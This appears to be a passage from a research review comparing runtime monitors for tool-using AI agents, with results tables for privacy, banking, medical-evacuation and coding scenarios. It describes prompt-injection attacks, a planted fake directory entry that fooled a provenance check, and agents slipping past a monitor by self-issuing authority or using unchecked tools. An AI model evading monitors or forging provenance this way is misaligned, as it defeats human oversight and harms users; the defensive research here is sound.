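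The table below gives the results for the shopping assistant. The first three columns show the share of attack dialogues that succeeded. The last two show the share of actual violations that got past C-Trace when the extractor missed each data category with 10% or 50% probability.

| Attack | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace, exact facts | C-Trace, 10% missed | C-Trace, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
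| Acting without consent | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| Undeclared purpose | 59% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collecting too much data | 90% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 28% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 20% |

Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in single messages, stopped most of the excessive data collection, which is visible in one call, but hardly any of the attacks that depended on an earlier consent or erasure request.

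When C-Trace had exact facts, no attack on the four agents got past it, and no harmless dialogue set off an alarm. This mainly confirms that C-Trace implements its own rules, since the separate program looked for the same patterns in the same trace. When the extractor missed 10% of categories, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the attack. When it instead added wrong categories at that rate, up to 16% of harmless dialogues set off an alarm.

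The figures for undeclared purposes are zero because the researchers corrupted only the data categories. The purpose of a call, which is the closest thing in C-Trace to a role or a task stage, stayed correct in every test. The noise figures therefore measure the effect of misreading what the agent did, not its context.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Researchers can also test a monitor on runs that others have recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* does this with three public collections. AgentDojo contains runs of assistants for banking, Slack, travel and office work, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks that are spread over several harmless-looking tool calls. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

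To apply the study's five rules on approval before risky actions, a script assigned each tool an action type by searching its name for words like "transfer".

| Recorded runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 23.6% |
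| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 16.3% |

The low figure for R-Judge is unsurprising, because most of its unsafe records are harmful only in what a text says, such as bad advice. The 29.3% matters more. It comes from a missing half of the rule:

```
The rule:                       flag IF risky(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a)
With no approvals in the log:   flag IF risky(a)
```

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the second condition is always true and the rule flags every risky action. A list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking runs, where legitimate tasks also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A monitor that blocked whatever these rules flagged would stop most ordinary banking work, and the study recommends using them only to choose which runs a person should review.

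Better parsing would not recover the approvals, because AgentDojo and STAC contain almost none. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything. STAC has more user turns, but only three of its 483 attacks contain a user's permission before the harmful step. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a written policy that requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would catch.

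None of the three attack collections records clock times either. A monitor can't check a rule such as "export only with a consent less than 24 hours old" if the log gives only the order of calls. The researchers therefore wrote their own logs. MonPoly permitted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These tests confirm that temporal logic can express such rules, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

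### Checking where a fact came from

Some of the recorded runs contain enough history for a more precise rule. In the banking runs, the researchers replaced "flag every unapproved payment" with "flag a payment to anyone who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data". For GPT-4o, the share of harmless runs flagged by the payment rule alone fell from 44% to 24%, though there were only 25 such runs, and the rule's detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. In 700 harmless runs pooled across models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

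The new rule relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. An attacker who controls something the agent reads can fake that record. The researchers planted a line that looked like a trusted directory entry and contained the attacker's details. The check then accepted the attacker in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and in 99% of the corresponding runs about e-mail recipients. The attack works on the monitor even if the agent ignores the planted line.

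The researchers repaired the check by making it accept a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as before. It would still fail against somebody who controls the account system or can forge a matching lookup. The weak and repaired checks give identical results on untouched logs, so testing them without an attacker doesn't reveal the difference.

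The clinics need the same protection for the context, so that an e-mail stating that a patient has moved to region B can't switch R2 off.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* lists twelve fields that future benchmarks should record for each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, its trust domain, the approval, the session, and the state before and after. Existing attack collections supply the tool and action and, in some runs, the object and recipient. The list has no separate fields for role, jurisdiction or the version of the rules. Benchmark designers could record these in the two state fields, but only if they simulate them.

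### Place, time and text

Some violations can't be detected from a single kind of evidence. Kekatos and six co-authors give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry other military cargo across the front line. The agent takes four steps, each lawful on its own: it requests the marking, plans a route across the line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft over. The cargo field on the amended list still reads "cargo", and only the free text mentions ammunition.

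The monitor from Kekatos's group has three separate checks: a temporal check that tracks the marking, a text check that finds the ammunition, and a spatial check that detects the crossing. The spatial check also covers data, because it treats computer systems as places and open channels as roads between them. Before anyone sends a patient's record, it can refuse to open a channel that would let the record reach a forbidden system. The group shows that no single formula in MonPoly's logic can express "a forbidden place is reachable" for networks of every size, and gives this as a reason for making the spatial check separate.

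Each check returns one of four verdicts, listed here from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated. The monitor combines them as follows:

```
verdict = satisfied                      if a condition that switches the rule on is false
          the worst of the checks        otherwise
```

"Presumably" means that a verdict rests on a rough method, in this case a search for certain words. It differs from the "undecided" of earlier sections, which results from missing events. The operator chooses whether to block a presumed violation or pass it to a person.

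The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for the evacuation agent:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three checks | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair (spatial and text) | 33% | 0% |
| All three, presumed violations go to a person | 11% | 0% |
| All three, presumed violations blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Filter that looks at one call at a time | 67% | 33% |

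None of the nine attacks succeeded, but with so few, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. The researchers also designed the attacks around their own checks, which made it likely that each check would prove necessary. The monitor made no mistakes on hundreds of randomly generated variations, but these came from the same families of attack.

The closed-loop tests, in which a planner can react to refusals, better show how much enforcement interferes with the task. A simple scripted planner tried to send casualties and their records to the fastest hospital, but did not take into account the rules on sharing records. Across 400 episodes, it broke the rules in 77% without the monitor and in none with it. With the monitor, record deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The monitor refused at least one action in 308 episodes, and the planner found a lawful alternative in 80.5% of these.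 In the other 60, no permitted hospital was reachable, so it was correct not to deliver the record.

Kekatos's group also replaced the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Under attack, the model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. The monitor refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode under attack and 4.6 when there was no attack, so it mostly disrupted harmless work.

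The most useful results came from attempts to get around the monitor. Three tools could place a record on a forbidden system without passing the spatial check. The agent could also satisfy the temporal check by issuing itself the authority to release a record. The researchers closed the first gap by routing every such tool through the spatial check, and the second by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any issued by the agent. Analyzing the formulas would not have revealed either fault, because neither was in the rules.

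### FORGE on running agents

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, which checks actions against a Datalog policy, on agents that were running and could respond to a refusal. Besides the customer-service trials, they report three comparisons:

| Test | Outcome counted | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with access to secret files, 5 trials | Leaks to an outside address | 5 | 0 |
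| Team of drug-safety agents, 15 trials | Unauthorised database queries | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, five rounds of 949 attacks | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |

In the AgentDojo test, both versions of the GPT-4o agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defence. The agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with it. With a simpler defence, in which a model chooses the permitted tools at the start, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of harmless tasks. A company choosing FORGE over the simpler defence would have to decide whether stopping about two more attacks in a hundred justifies completing about eleven fewer harmless tasks in a hundred.

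FORGE's results depend heavily on the policy it enforces. Under a stricter policy that forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the agent finished only 33.2% of harmless tasks. The better policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its recipient or target came from, much like the payee rule.

Blocking an action can also help an agent complete its task. In the airline trials, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 combinations of task and model. The success rate on these was 31.1 percentage points higher than on the same combinations without FORGE, apparently because the agent received an explanation and tried a permitted action instead.

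In another case, a coding assistant's rules depend on the stage of the work. The assistant may not publish code until security scans have covered every recent edit. A scan run before an edit doesn't cover it, because FORGE tracks which events each scan depended on. If the assistant changes more than 1,000 lines without a scan, FORGE also forbids further editing until the assistant runs one. This case is a demonstration without measured success rates.

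### Did the rules change, and was the monitor ever unsure?

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* counts FORGE among the monitors that have standing rules and no model of a task's progress. The coding example fits that description poorly, since an edit brings a ban on publishing into force and a scan lifts it. The written policy is fixed, but what it permits changes during the run. The four studies compare as follows:

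| Study | What changed the agent's duties during a run | How the monitor treated a missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| C-Trace | Erasure requests, which start a ban on disclosure | A missed data category counted as absent |
| Replay study | Almost nothing in the recorded runs; consent and the passage of time in the written logs | A missing approval counted as no approval |
| Multi-aspect study | Crossing the front line, which switches on the cargo rule | An object with no recorded location counted as not being in the place named by the rule |
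| FORGE | Approvals, scans and contact with untrusted text | Any fact it could not derive counted as false |

The duties changed in three of the four tests, though in narrow ways. Crossing the front line was the closest any test came to a change of jurisdiction. No agent changed roles during a run, and nobody amended the rules. C-Trace's consent rule, as written, requires only that consent was given at some earlier point, so withdrawing it would not end the permission.

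Each monitor treated missing facts as false, so it always produced a definite set of applicable rules. Missing data about an approval could therefore block a lawful action, and missing data about an aircraft's position could leave the cargo rule switched off. Kekatos and co-authors list uncertain switching conditions as future work, and Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending FORGE's policy language with time and probability.

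*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) deals with approvals that go out of date. In its example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The controller stores every fact, rule version and authority behind an approval. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the controller decides again. This is also the only design here that handles not knowing which rules apply. If the controller can't determine which version of a policy governs a case, it pauses the action.

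The test used 42 scripted cases and no live agent. The controller found 15 approvals that had become invalid. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it could not have found any of the 15 invalid approvals. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim.

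Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, deal with uncertain facts. In one example, an agent removes private data from file *a*, merges the result with file *b* and sends it out. File *a* contains private data with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and file *b* contains private data with probability 0.2. A monitor that rounds each probability to true or false concludes that the removal worked and that *b* is clean, so it lets the file go. The actual risk is much higher:

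```
If the three are independent:   0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
                                0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

Worst case:                     min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2     = 0.300
```

Calculating the worst case requires no assumption about how errors are related, which avoids the double counting and undercounting that come with treating them as independent. An exact calculation takes too long for large examples, so the monitor computes an upper limit instead. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that the monitor balances security and usefulness better than earlier methods on recorded and simulated work with files and tools. They assume that an attacker can't influence how often the detectors fail.

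The uncertain facts in these tests concern the data, such as whether a file is private. The calculation could include "this patient lives in region A" in the same way, which would make it uncertain whether R2 applies. If region B also requires disclosure, the monitor would need an upper limit on the risk of withholding the record as well.

### An experiment that would test both

A suitable experiment would run live agents in a simulated group of clinics with its own clock. During each run, the simulator would change the agent's role, the patient's region, the emergency status, the task stage and occasionally the rules themselves. Simulated clinicians would need turns to approve things, as in τ-bench, and some runs would include planted false statements, as in AgentDojo. Because the simulator causes every change, it can keep a complete record of the true context. A second team should read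 the English rules and work out which are in force at each moment, so that the scoring doesn't repeat a mistake in the monitor.

The runs should come in matched pairs that contain the same tool call and differ only in an earlier event. The earlier example of the 14:30 sending without consent would serve, with an emergency that ended at 13:00 in one run and ends at 15:30 in the other. The correct verdicts at 14:30 depend on what the log contains:

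| What the monitor can read | Emergency ended at 13:00 | Emergency ends at 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | Breach | Lawful |
| Log without the end of the emergency | Undecided | Undecided |
| Complete log, plus a false e-mail that the emergency is continuing | Breach | Lawful |

A check based only on the type of action gives both runs the same verdict, so if the log is complete, the check is wrong about one of them. Using both runs therefore avoids the problem in the replay study, where a keyword list could perform as well as a temporal monitor.

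The tests would compare five monitors. The first reads the context only at the start. The second uses the latest logged value and treats missing facts as false. The third keeps every possible state, the fourth assigns probabilities and weighs consequences, and the fifth is a language model that reads the rules and the log. To compare verdicts fairly, researchers should first replay identical traces through all five. They should then let each monitor control live agents, because an agent may try another way to do the same thing after a refusal.

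The tests have to score three things separately: whether the monitor's list of rules in force is right, whether its verdicts are right, and what happens to patients' records as a result. The verdict score should count firm verdicts that are wrong or unsupported by the log. The tests should also report how often the monitor was undecided, because a monitor that is always undecided makes neither error. The results score should count breaches, lawful transfers that the monitor held back, and reports that never reached the privacy officer.

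Such tests would need more runs than most of the studies above used. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor errs in fewer than 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 independent runs without an error, for each monitor and each kind of gap in the log.

The experiment could also show that the more elaborate monitors aren't worth building. If the monitor that uses the latest logged value makes almost as few errors as the one that keeps every possible state, the clinics should choose the simpler design and spend the money on better logs. The result would depend heavily on how often events go missing, so the experiment should use a rate estimated from real records, for example by comparing a few months of the clinics' emergency log with the duty managers' phone records.
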